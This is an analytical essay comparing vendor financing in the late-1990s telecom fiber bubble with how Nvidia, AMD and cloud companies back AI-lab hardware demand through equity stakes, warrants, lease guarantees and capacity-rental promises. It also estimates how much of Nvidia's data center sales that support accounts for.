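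Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, later wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. When the fiber carrier Level 3 reported its third-quarter 2000 results, its head, James Crowe, told analysts that such growth proved the supply of fiber couldn't keep up with demand. Odlyzko quotes both men in *Internet growth* and points out that nobody had produced hard data for the claim.

Simple arithmetic was enough to refute the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown from its late 1994 level to about 250 million terabytes a month six years later, roughly ten thousand times the actual 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that the higher figure would have required each of 150 million US users to receive about 5 megabits per second, day and night, when most people had modems that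 managed at best about 0.03.

Measurements also contradicted the idea that users would fill whatever capacity carriers built. JANET, the British academic network, doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998 and announced that use of the new link was brisk, but traffic rose by less than a third, according to its own records.

Odlyzko learned from replies to his message that many engineers at large carriers had stopped believing the claim by the late 1990s. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and some found the claim useful when they wanted a bigger budget. Managers at Genuity, another carrier, feared that publishing a lower number would make people think the company was losing market share. Staff at AT&T's internet unit were telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. Because AT&T's own traffic was growing only about fourfold, they believed they were losing share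 when their share was doubling. These are memories from a decade later, and Odlyzko warned that memories can change.

The exchange with the engineers grew out of a paper by Odlyzko. In its abstract, which Forno (2010) circulated in *Paper on technoratti gullability*, Odlyzko called gullibility "the principal cause of bubbles". Couper and colleagues put more weight on real uncertainty. Odlyzko has the better case on traffic, since anyone could have done the arithmetic and his estimate was public by 1998. It was much harder to know what people would pay for the new services, or which carriers would survive.

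### Two ways to get equipment sales wrong

The first error is to misjudge how much capacity will be used. Odlyzko says the telecom industry did this twice, first by assuming an impossible growth rate for the internet and then by applying that rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only 10% of US long-distance bandwidth and was doubling each year. Private data lines used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, while voice calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. At those rates, total demand would grow fourfold in four years, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual growth. Galbi, in *Growth in the "New Economy"*, likewise found that the internet's growth had not yet had much effect on total bandwidth in use.

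If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold over those four years, and even a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too small. A carrier that believed the claim had good reason to keep building.

The second error is to forecast use correctly but assume that equipment sales will follow it. A forecast at the end of 2000 that internet traffic would keep doubling every year would have been nearly right. By December 2003, traffic had reached between 140,000 and 250,000 terabytes a month, about seven times its level three years before, according to Odlyzko's slides at the University of Minnesota. But carriers' capital spending had collapsed, so a forecast that equipment sales would follow traffic would have been badly wrong.

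Suppose, for example, that a carrier's traffic doubles from 100 units to 200, and it spends $100 million to add 100 units of capacity at $1 million each. The next year traffic doubles again, and the carrier needs another 200 units. If the price per unit has halved, it spends $100 million again, so its supplier's sales don't grow. If the price has fallen by 60%, sales drop to $80 million. If the carrier had started with 100 units of traffic and capacity for 800, it could have gone three years without buying anything.

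Doms calculates that the capacity of leading fiber systems grew by 115% a year between 1996 and 2000. If the price of a system had stayed the same, the cost per unit of capacity would have fallen by more than half each year.

Revenue can also fail to keep up with use. In 2000, the internet was about to overtake voice as the largest source of US long-distance traffic. Yet Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that it brought in less than $25 billion a year, while the whole telephone industry took in around $300 billion. Powell said many carriers had learned painfully that more traffic didn't always bring a matching rise in revenue. Without that revenue, they had to pay for new equipment with investors' or suppliers' money.

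### What happened to the networks

Most network users barely noticed the crash that hit equipment makers. Total telecom service revenue was still rising, according to Odlyzko, because growth in mobile and data services made up for the decline in long-distance calls. Powell counted 23 bankruptcies among wireline and fixed wireless carriers between November 2001 and July 2002, and said customers had suffered only the most minor disruptions.

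Bankruptcy did lower the cost of the capacity. A transatlantic cable that the carrier 360networks had built for $850 million sold for $18 million, and cost $10 million a year to run, according to slides from the University of Minnesota (2005). To cover running costs and earn a 10% return on the original price, an owner would have needed revenue of $95 million a year. At the resale price, less than $12 million was enough. The buyer could therefore charge about an eighth as much and earn the same rate of return, leaving aside the eventual cost of replacing the cable.

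A rival that had paid full price for its own cable then had to compete with those charges, and nobody had much reason to order a new cable. The 360networks cable alone had enough working equipment in mid-2003 to carry 192 gigabits per second, nearly three times the average internet traffic across the Atlantic.

The size of the glut depended on what people counted. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* pointed out that some calls from Boston to London still failed to connect, partly because long-distance phone traffic ran separately from the internet backbone. Fiber also can't carry traffic until a carrier installs equipment at both ends, and the 500-fold estimate counts what the fiber could have carried with the best available equipment.

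*Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) described a huge excess of long-distance fiber but a smaller excess of optical and routing equipment, which was becoming obsolete. Equipment sales could therefore recover while much of the fiber stayed unused. Doms reported that US business investment in communications equipment fell by 21% in 2001 and 10% in 2002, then rose by 15% in 2003.

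Traffic did grow into some of the spare capacity, but even if every kind of traffic had doubled each year, using up a surplus of 25 to 125 times would have taken about five to seven years. Coffman and Odlyzko expected a rough balance between supply and demand sooner, within a few years of 2001. Britain's railways had a similar history after their crash in the late 1840s. Between 1850 and 1900, their traffic and revenue grew tenfold, while track length only tripled.

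### Cause, amplifier or symptom

Supplier loans were a small part of the money behind the boom. Listed US carriers' debt rose from about $155 billion at the end of 1995 to about $380 billion at the end of 2000, according to figures in *Financing of Publicly-Traded "New Economy" Firms in the United States* (2001), by the Federal Reserve economist Antoniewicz. Lucent, Nortel and Cisco had together promised customers around the world about $15 billion in financing, and customers had drawn only part of it. Antoniewicz could not find a total for all suppliers.

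Antoniewicz's data allow a rough upper estimate of the share of capital spending that suppliers financed. Carriers with weak credit ratings were the most likely to need a supplier's help. Between 1996 and 2000 they raised a net $116 billion, of which $60 billion came from bonds, $27 billion from shares and $29 billion from other borrowing. She thought this last amount was mainly bank loans, but she calculated it by subtracting bonds from total debt, so it should include supplier loans too. Even if suppliers had lent all $29 billion, they would have paid for only about 7% of listed carriers' capital spending over those five years, or 18% of the spending above the 1995 level. The estimate leaves out foreign carriers and supplier loans that customers had repaid by selling bonds or shares, so the true share could be somewhat higher, but it is probably lower because banks lent a great deal.

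Timing also suggests that other investors mattered more than vendors. Weak carriers raised money at a yearly rate of $45 billion in the first half of 2000 and only $2 billion in the second half, but Lucent didn't tighten its lending until late that year. Even if all of Lucent's unused commitments, about $6 billion, had gone to US carriers, they would have replaced less than two months of the missing money. Carriers kept spending by drawing on their cash. Their capital spending was slightly higher in the second half of 2000 than in the first, so it still looked healthy months after investors had pulled out.

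Vendor financing therefore mainly made the overbuilding worse. Carriers would have overbuilt without it, because most had other money and many believed the same false traffic forecast. But Lucent's loans did lead start-ups such as Winstar to place orders they wouldn't otherwise have placed. Vendor financing also made the bust worse for suppliers, who had lent to their weakest customers and lost the loans and the orders at the same time. A forecaster in 1999 who knew about every supplier loan might have cut the estimate of future equipment sales by a tenth or a fifth, but it would still have been far too high.

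## The forms of supplier-backed financing in AI infrastructure

Unlike Lucent, which mostly lent money to its customers, AI suppliers mostly buy shares in their customers, give customers shares in the supplier, guarantee rent, or promise to rent capacity that nobody else takes. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in August 2026, "We're not making loans," according to Fortune (2026). Cloud companies also invest in the labs that rent from them.

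Nvidia comes closest to lending when it gives customers extra time to pay. Nvidia (2026) reported in its filing for the quarter to July 26, 2026 that payment is usually due shortly after delivery, but buyers with investment-grade credit may get from 90 days to a year for large data centers. Customers owed it $63.1 billion at the end of that quarter, or about 60 days of sales, compared with 102 days at Lucent in 2000. Five direct customers owed 70% of the total. The companies that get the most time to pay could easily borrow elsewhere, so few of their orders are likely to depend on Nvidia's credit, unlike the orders that start-ups placed with Lucent.

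Most of Nvidia's other support consists of promises. The table lists the amounts from the July filing, which also covers the Ohio guarantee Nvidia signed in August.

| Nvidia's promise | Maximum, $ billion | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Buy shares in AI labs, infrastructure financiers and other private companies | 25 | When each investment's conditions are met |
| Rent capacity from AI clouds | 36 | When neither other customers nor Nvidia's own researchers have taken up the capacity |
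| Lease data centers intended for others | 20 | When the leases begin, unless someone has taken them over |
| Guarantee AI clouds' data center leases | 3.5 | When a cloud company defaults |
| Guarantee OpenAI's leases in Ohio | 105 | When the tenant defaults after a lease has begun |

A total of these amounts would not be useful, because Nvidia expects to pay for most of the shares within months but may never pay anything under the Ohio guarantee.

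### Buying shares in a customer

When Nvidia buys new shares in OpenAI, the lab can spend the cash on whatever it likes. Some of it can return to Nvidia through the cloud companies that OpenAI rents from.

A shareholder has no right to interest or repayment. If OpenAI failed, its lenders would have first claim on what was left, and Nvidia would probably lose its whole stake. Lucent, as a lender, had a claim on Winstar's equipment. Lucent could also call in its money, and did so when it took nearly all of the Siemens loan from Winstar, but a shareholder can't. Once a lab has sold the shares, it can keep the cash even if the supplier changes its mind, though an investment that the supplier has only promised is less reliable.

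In September 2025, Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Under a letter of intent, OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest as the systems were deployed, according to Lifeboat Foundation's repost of the announcement, *OpenAI and NVIDIA Announce Strategic Partnership to Deploy 10 Gigawatts*. The first systems were due in the second half of 2026.

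The plan amounted to $10 billion of investment per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the servers and networks for a gigawatt cost $26 billion, so Nvidia would have paid for 38% of the equipment. OpenAI or its cloud companies would still have needed other money to get each batch of systems running, because the investment was to follow deployment.

Within weeks, Nvidia warned that the letter might never become a final agreement (Zuhair, *NVIDIA Says There's No Guarantee OpenAI Will Proceed*). It didn't become one in its original form. Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in a funding round that OpenAI closed in March 2026. A forecast that counted the $100 billion as committed would have been $70 billion too high.

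OpenAI's hardware plans grew despite Nvidia's smaller equity investment, partly because Nvidia had also started to support OpenAI with guarantees. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a Q&A about the Ohio deal, puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute, more than the letter of intent had called for.

Nvidia seems to have paid for its OpenAI shares in instalments. Its net additions to private shareholdings were $17.9 billion in the three months to April 2026, well short of $30 billion, and $13.1 billion in the next three months. Some of this money went to other companies.

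Nvidia's accounts record its investments in customers separately from the chip sales they help pay for. It records the sales as revenue. It records shares in private companies as assets at the price it paid, and adjusts their value when it finds that a company's worth has fallen or when a comparable deal sets a new price. Gains and losses go into "other income", below operating profit. Gains on all its shareholdings, public and private, came to $23.7 billion in the six months to July 2026, about 17% of its pre-tax income.

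A supplier that holds shares in its customers can therefore look more profitable while they are raising money and less profitable when they can't. When a Lucent customer failed, Lucent recorded a charge for bad debts, which readers could compare with the company's loans. If an AI lab failed, Nvidia would write down its shares in the lab, but its income statement would not show any link between the write-down and chips it had sold months or years before.

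US accounting rules treat a payment from a seller to its customer as a discount, which the seller must subtract from revenue, unless the seller gets something of equal value in return. Shares bought at a fair price count as equal value, so the seller deducts nothing. This is reasonable for investors in Nvidia, since the company owns the shares, but it means forecasters can't find supplier-backed demand by looking for deductions from revenue.

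Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in those six months, equal to 57% of the cash its operations produced. Some of those companies aren't customers, so the total is an upper limit on the cash customers got from Nvidia through share purchases.

### Giving a buyer shares

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in general-purpose AI chips, made a different deal with OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips over several years, beginning with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD issued OpenAI a warrant, which gives it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each.

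OpenAI's warrant vests, or becomes usable, in parts. The first part vests when the first gigawatt is in place, and further parts vest as OpenAI's purchases grow toward 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, ending at $600, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones.

AMD pays no cash under its warrant to OpenAI. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because 160 million new shares would give OpenAI about 9% of the enlarged company. If OpenAI stopped buying early, the rest of the warrant wouldn't vest. AMD would lose the orders but have no loan to write off.

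The warrant costs AMD the most when the deal goes well. At $600 a share, 160 million shares are worth $96 billion. If AMD's equipment costs about as much as Epoch AI's average, 6 gigawatts would cost roughly $156 billion, so OpenAI could recover more than 60% of the price. At around $200 a share, near AMD's price after the announcement, the 160 million shares would be worth $32 billion, or about a fifth of the equipment's price, though the stock would not have met several of the share-price targets.

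For a buyer, this is closer to a rebate than a loan. A start-up with no money could order from Lucent because Lucent provided credit before payment was due. OpenAI has to find money for AMD's first gigawatt before it gets any shares. It could then sell those shares or borrow against them to help pay for the next gigawatt, but only if AMD's share price has held up. A fall in AI stocks would shrink the rebate just as other investors were becoming less willing to fund OpenAI.

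AMD accounts for the warrant as a discount because it gets nothing for it except the order. It estimates the warrant's value on the date it was granted and subtracts a portion of that value from revenue as OpenAI buys chips. If AMD sold OpenAI $100 million of chips and the matching part of the warrant had been worth $10 million on the grant date, it would report $90 million in revenue. The deduction would stay at $10 million even if AMD's share price later tripled, so it could be much smaller than OpenAI's gain from the warrant.

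Without AMD's warrant, OpenAI might have bought the same amount of compute from Nvidia. In that case, the warrant changed OpenAI's supplier but not the total amount of compute, and removing all 6 gigawatts from a forecast of world compute would cut too much.

Suppliers can also receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares. In the three months to July 2026, Nvidia received warrants for shares in publicly traded companies. It initially valued the warrants at $824 million but put off recognising most of that amount as profit.

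### Guaranteeing the rent

The largest guarantee is for a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia (2026) announced on August 17 that SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, would build, own and operate the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia also said it would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

A developer that borrows to build such a site needs to show its lenders that someone will pay rent for a long time. OpenAI doesn't yet have a credit rating that would satisfy them, so Nvidia is providing a guarantee backed by its own credit. The guarantee covers "land, power and shell", meaning the site, its electricity and the building without the computers.

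Nvidia signed a smaller deal than the headlines suggested. Its announcement described OpenAI as the customer for 8 gigawatts, but its guarantees cover 4.25 gigawatts of computing load and are capped at a combined $105 billion. Nvidia has an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more. It had reportedly considered guaranteeing about $250 billion (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*).

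The cap works out at almost $25 billion per gigawatt, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of building the facility. The cap is higher partly because the guarantee runs for 20 years and covers part of the rent and the power payments, which have to pay for interest and electricity as well as construction.

#### What would happen in a default

Nvidia's liability if OpenAI stopped paying would depend on the timing, because each guarantee generally takes effect only when the lease for that phase begins. SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases, averaging a little under half a gigawatt each, and expects to complete the first in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. If OpenAI ran out of money in 2027, Nvidia would generally owe nothing under the guarantees, and SB Energy and its lenders would be left with an unfinished site.

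After a lease has begun, Nvidia would have to pay if the tenant defaulted in certain ways. It has guaranteed only defined portions of the lease and power payments, along with a residual value commitment, so it wouldn't have to take over the whole lease. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes the main document as a residual value guaranty, a promise to make up the difference if an asset or lease is worth less than a stated minimum.

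As a simplified example of such a promise, suppose OpenAI's rent on one phase is $1 billion a year, the guaranteed minimum is $800 million, and OpenAI defaults. The owner then looks for another tenant.

- If the new tenant pays $900 million, Nvidia owes nothing and the owner loses $100 million a year.
- If the new tenant pays $600 million, Nvidia adds $200 million.
- If nobody takes the space, Nvidia pays the full $800 million.

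The guarantor's loss therefore depends on the market for data centers at the time as well as on OpenAI. If OpenAI failed because a rival had taken its customers, the rival might want the building, but if demand for AI had fallen short everywhere, the owner would have trouble finding another tenant. Nvidia would then be paying rent on an empty site while its chip sales were also falling. Lucent likewise lost money on its loans at the same time as it lost orders.

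A guarantor that pays someone else's debt can normally claim the money back from the debtor, so Nvidia could seek reimbursement from OpenAI. The claim would have real value if OpenAI had abandoned one phase but stayed in business. If OpenAI went bankrupt, Nvidia would probably have to share what was left with other creditors.

In return for the guarantee, Nvidia requires the site to host only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. This excludes AMD's chips and the ones that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It could also make a default more expensive, because it rules out replacement tenants that prefer other chips. Nvidia could reduce that problem by waiving the condition, but it would lose the sales it had wanted from the site.

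At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt, servers and networks for the Ohio site's 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $110 billion. Nvidia's own estimate of roughly $600 billion for up to 16 gigawatts at OpenAI implies at least $37.5 billion per gigawatt, or about $160 billion for the site. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia would make a gross profit of between $80 billion and $120 billion on the first set of equipment, roughly the most it could have to pay under the guarantee. The tenant might also replace the chips several times in 20 years.

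That calculation assumes somebody buys the chips. The guarantee helps finance the building, but OpenAI or its partners still have to find the $110 billion to $160 billion to fill it with computers. A forecaster can reasonably assume the guarantee makes the shell and the power connection more likely, but it is weaker evidence that the computers will arrive.

#### How the guarantees appear in the accounts

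Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantees after its July quarter ended, so that quarter's balance sheet shows no debt for them. They appear in a note as "maximum gross exposure", together with $3.5 billion of older guarantees for AI cloud companies' leases.

Nvidia treats its older guarantees of cloud companies' rent as credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out if someone else fails to pay. It has to record them at fair value, roughly what another company would charge to take on the risk, and it described that value as not significant. The guarantees could cost Nvidia $3.5 billion, but they have almost no effect on its balance sheet unless a default becomes more likely. Nvidia's exposure falls as the cloud companies pay their rent over five to seven years, and they have put $712 million in escrow, which would cover about a fifth of the $3.5 billion.

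Nvidia's maximum exposure under its guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion by the end of the October quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported that Nvidia had paid nothing under them by October 25. The $118 billion is therefore the most Nvidia could owe, not money it has paid, a distinction that people missed with Lucent's $8.1 billion of commitments.

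Lucent's commitments in September 2000 equalled 28% of its yearly revenue. Nvidia's $108.5 billion of guarantees also equalled 28% of its revenue, annualized from the July quarter. But Lucent's commitments were almost six times its yearly profit, while Nvidia's were less than half of its yearly profit, so Nvidia could survive a default that would have ruined Lucent. Nvidia's ability to pay protects the building's owner and the lenders, but a lab that defaulted would still lose its place in the building.

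The guarantee also gives Nvidia less day-to-day power over OpenAI than Lucent had over Winstar, because Winstar kept needing new loans, while OpenAI needs no new money from Nvidia to keep a lease that has already begun. One event that would end the guarantees is OpenAI getting a satisfactory credit rating, at which point the owner would no longer need Nvidia's support.

Google has made similar promises on a smaller scale. In 2025 it agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of the obligations of Fluidstack, a neocloud that was leasing data centers from the bitcoin miner TeraWulf, and received warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf. In a similar deal involving another miner, Cipher Mining, Google backed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and received warrants for around 5% of Cipher. The landlords gave Google warrants in return for the guarantees, whereas in Ohio Nvidia benefits mainly from the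 exclusive right to supply the site.

### Promising to rent unused capacity

A neocloud has to buy its chips before it knows how much customers will pay to rent them. Nvidia can reduce that risk by promising to rent any chips that customers don't.

CoreWeave disclosed one such agreement in September 2025. Nvidia agreed that until April 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell to other customers. The order had an initial value of $6.3 billion. Nvidia was already a shareholder in CoreWeave and its main supplier of chips.

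By July 2026 Nvidia had committed $36 billion to agreements with AI cloud companies, with the first payments due in its fiscal year 2028. Under these agreements, the cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to renting some of the capacity. If another customer offers more, the cloud company can stop supplying Nvidia and sell to that customer. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as others use the capacity, or as Nvidia uses it for its own research. Under certain conditions, Nvidia also receives part of what the other customers pay.

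Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips using an $800 million bank loan, and Nvidia promises to rent the chips itself for $200 million a year for five years if nobody else does. If customers rent them for $300 million a year, Nvidia pays nothing and may get a share of the rent. Kress described this as being paid twice, once for the hardware and again from the rent.

If no customers come, Nvidia pays back the full $1 billion price of the chips over the five years and gets to use them in exchange. The chips cost Nvidia about $250 million to make. Leaving aside interest and the cost of running the chips, the bank can get its $800 million back whether or not customers come.

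If a neocloud came to depend on rent from Nvidia, the arrangement would look a little like Lucent's alleged secret promises to take back its distributors' unsold equipment. But Nvidia discloses its promises, and the neocloud owns and installs the chips. That difference matters a great deal when counting compute, since the chips would be in a data center, ready to run, and Nvidia could use them. The resemblance matters more when forecasting next year's chip sales, because a neocloud in that position would have little reason to order more chips.

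The accounting treatment depends on whether Nvidia gets real value for its rent. If it gets useful computing at a market price, it can record the chip sale in full and treat the rent as a separate cost. This treatment is easier to defend while Nvidia's own researchers are short of compute than it would be after a crash, when the capacity might sit idle. Nvidia lists the $36 billion in a table of future commitments, not among its debts.

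Kress also argued that independent investors judge every deal on its merits. They do decide for themselves whether to lend, but Nvidia's promise is one of the merits they judge. Fortune explained that Nvidia's guarantee of a minimum share of the capacity is what satisfies the banks. Orders funded by bank loans that depend on such a promise therefore count as supplier-backed demand.

Nvidia takes on more risk when it signs a lease itself than when it guarantees another company's lease, because a guarantor pays only if the tenant defaults. It has agreed to about $20 billion of data center leases that it expects to pass on to other companies, and it remains the tenant until it does. The leases last around 15 years and should start between its fiscal years 2028 and 2029. They let Nvidia reserve land and power before it knows which customer will use them. This makes an announced site weaker evidence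 of demand than usual, because the building may be leased but have no user.

#### Loans against chips

Most of a neocloud's money comes from lenders other than its suppliers. In 2023 CoreWeave borrowed up to $2.3 billion from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone, with its Nvidia chips as collateral. It has since taken out much larger loans the same way.

Typically, the neocloud sets up a subsidiary that owns the chips and holds the contract with the customer renting them. The customer pays the subsidiary, which covers its running costs and repays the lenders before passing anything on to the parent. The contract is usually take-or-pay, so the customer must pay for the agreed capacity even if it goes unused.

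Chips lose value quickly, so lenders want most of their money back within a few years and depend heavily on the customer's contract. If the customer defaults, the lenders can take the chips, but they would have to rent or sell them in the same market that caused the default. The chips would probably keep running under a new owner.

These loans count as independent demand when the customer can pay out of its own earnings, as Microsoft can. It is less clear whether they do when the customer is a lab. In July 2025 CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. Nvidia already owned part of CoreWeave and later invested in OpenAI, so without lending to either, it had helped fund both the company that bought its chips and the company that would pay to rent them.

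Nvidia has also begun to invest in companies that finance AI infrastructure. In July 2026 it held $3.3 billion of their shares and could lose up to $4.7 billion on some of these investments, including money it had promised but not yet paid. The Next Web reported that Nvidia had lined up firms including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs to support a plan to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. That figure is a fundraising goal, so forecasts shouldn't count it as signed financing.

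### Cloud companies that invest in their tenants

Microsoft is the earliest example of a cloud company that backs its own customer. It had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by 2025 and held about 27% of the company after OpenAI reorganised that October. As part of the reorganisation agreement, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft's commitment equals only about 5% of that order, so OpenAI has to get nearly all the money to pay for it elsewhere. But OpenAI still depends on investors, and Microsoft has to decide how many data centers to build before OpenAI has paid. Microsoft has more at risk in those data centers than in its original investment.

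Unlike a chipmaker, which has no further use of a chip after selling it, a cloud company would keep its buildings and servers if OpenAI failed and could quickly rent them to someone else. It would lose money if the next customer paid less, or if it had designed the site so closely around one lab that others didn't want it.

Microsoft's accounts partly link its investment in OpenAI to its sales to OpenAI. It owned enough of OpenAI to use the equity method, so it recorded its share of OpenAI's losses as its own. In the quarter to September 2025, those losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. If OpenAI paid Microsoft $1 billion in rent and OpenAI's losses grew by the same amount, Microsoft, with a 27% stake, would record $1 billion of revenue and a $270 million loss. The loss appears in other income, so Azure's reported growth is the same as if the rent had come from a customer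 in which Microsoft had no stake.

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 through notes convertible into shares, and Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud and training partner. As other investors paid higher prices for Anthropic's shares, Amazon raised the value of its holding and recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. A new funding round can therefore give Amazon a profit on its shares and Anthropic more money to spend on Amazon's servers.

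Google has invested in Anthropic too, and owned about 14% of it in early 2025. That October, Anthropic announced plans to use up to one million of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. This made Google an investor in Anthropic, its cloud provider and the designer of the chips. Because the announcement said "up to", the million chips are better treated as a maximum than as an order.

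The November 2025 agreement between Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia combined a chipmaker's investment with a cloud company's. Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure computing capacity running on Nvidia chips. If both suppliers invested the full amount, their investment would equal half of that commitment. Anthropic could spend the money elsewhere, including on servers from Amazon and Google, so nobody could trace a dollar of investment to a particular Nvidia chip.

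## Does supplier financing overstate AI demand?

Many buyers of AI hardware rely on their suppliers for money or guarantees, but that alone doesn't prove they are ordering too much. The argument that they are has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Suppliers' money pays for a material share of AI hardware orders.
2. Those orders would shrink without it.
3. End users' payments won't grow fast enough to replace it.
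4. Present orders therefore overstate lasting demand.

Any of the premises could be true while the others are false, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### How much of a year's chip sales suppliers support

Nvidia is the best test case because it sells the most AI chips and publishes figures on its support for customers. Its revenue for the four quarters to October 25, 2026 was about $361 billion. Nvidia (2026) reported $68.1 billion for the first quarter of that period, and the company later reported $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion for the last two. Revenue in the second quarter of the period would be about $81 billion if growth was steady from January to July. Data center products made up 93% of revenue in the latest quarter and probably a little less before that, so they brought in roughly $330 billion over the year.

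In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia added a net $31 billion to its shareholdings in private companies. If those companies spent two-thirds of the money on renting compute, and half of that rent paid for Nvidia hardware, about $10 billion would have returned to Nvidia, or 3% of the year's data center sales. This is a low estimate of the supplier-backed share because it leaves out Nvidia's investments in the other six months, its promises to rent capacity, and the money that cloud companies put into labs.

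A middle estimate counts all the support that could plausibly have led to a chip order during the year. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares of all kinds in those six months, and by July it had promised to rent up to $36 billion of capacity from AI clouds. Together these come to $78 billion, or 24% of sales. The estimate excludes the $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site, the largest figure in the debate over Nvidia's financing. The site's first building won't be ready until 2028, so the guarantee led to few, if any, of Nvidia's chip sales in 2026.

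The middle estimate may count some money twice. Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips with $200 million it raised by selling shares to Nvidia and $800 million from a bank, which lends because Nvidia has promised to rent up to $1 billion of the capacity. Adding the share purchase to the promise gives $1.2 billion of support for a $1 billion order. When forecasters add up several companies' accounts, they can count a dollar that Nvidia invests in a lab three times: as the lab's funding, as a cloud company's revenue and as Nvidia's revenue.

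The estimate could also be too low, because a small amount of support can bring in much more money from others. If the bank would have refused to lend without Nvidia's $200 million investment, the whole $1 billion order depended on it.

secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits the latest quarter's data center sales into $60.1 billion to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. For a high estimate, suppose that everyone in the second group needed a supplier's help and that a quarter of the hyperscalers' purchases were for labs that suppliers had funded. Supplier-backed orders would then be $62.5 billion, or 58% of the total. This must be too high, since many industrial companies can pay for their own chips.

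| Estimate | What it counts as supplier-backed | Share of Nvidia's data center sales |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A third of Nvidia's net investment in private companies over six months | 3% |
| Middle | All of Nvidia's share purchases over six months, plus all its promises to rent capacity | 24% |
| High | All sales outside the hyperscalers, plus a quarter of sales to them | 58% |

A reasonable working range is a tenth to a third. Correcting for double counting and for investments in companies that aren't customers would lower the middle estimate, while including the bank loans that Nvidia's support makes possible would raise it. Even a tenth would be material, and it would exceed the 7% of US carriers' capital spending that telecom suppliers could have financed in the late 1990s, although that spending included buildings and cables as well as equipment.

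Sales growth depends more on supported customers than total sales do. Sales to customers outside the hyperscalers rose 195% in a year, while all data center sales rose 110%, so this group accounted for about 56% of the increase but only 44% of sales. Extending the recent growth rate assumes that the customers most likely to need support will keep getting it.

### What the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion counts

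Much larger figures for AI financing are easy to mistake for supplier support. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 was the first to include a section on borrowing for data centers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Fed counted more than $1 trillion of signed leases that hadn't begun, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. The commitments belong to Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

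Very little of that total is help for customers. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) recalculated the total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion, made up of $1.14 trillion of future leases, $1.93 trillion of purchase contracts and $115 billion of guarantees for other companies. Guarantees were about 4% of the total, or 7% including the Ohio guarantee, which Nvidia signed after the date of the accounts.

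The two largest items that Cape Fear Advisors lists are Alphabet's $707 billion of purchase contracts and Microsoft's $329 billion of future leases. Alphabet's contracts cover energy and content as well as hardware, so not all of the $3 trillion is for AI. Microsoft is a customer when it promises to pay rent, so its leases are a sign of demand from a company with large earnings. They also make the buildings more likely to be built.

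Lichtenberg reports that the same seven companies' recorded debt was expected to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026. The Fed warned that the $3 trillion in commitments is "not directly comparable" with debt, so the two figures can't be added to get the total the companies owe.

The commitments are undiscounted, so a dollar due in 20 years counts the same as one due tomorrow. A lease at $100 million a year for 20 years adds $2 billion to the Fed's total. At an interest rate of 6%, the same payments would repay a loan of about $1.15 billion, which is the amount a balance sheet would show.

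Debt is also money a company has already received and must repay. Under a purchase contract, the company is still waiting for the goods, and under a guarantee it may never have to pay anything. Meta, for example, has guaranteed the value of its Louisiana data center buildings but recorded no liability, because it thinks it is unlikely to have to pay.

The same building can also appear in two companies' obligations. A developer borrows to build a data center, and its lenders rely on a hyperscaler's lease for repayment. Adding the developer's loan to the hyperscaler's future rent counts the cost of the building twice.

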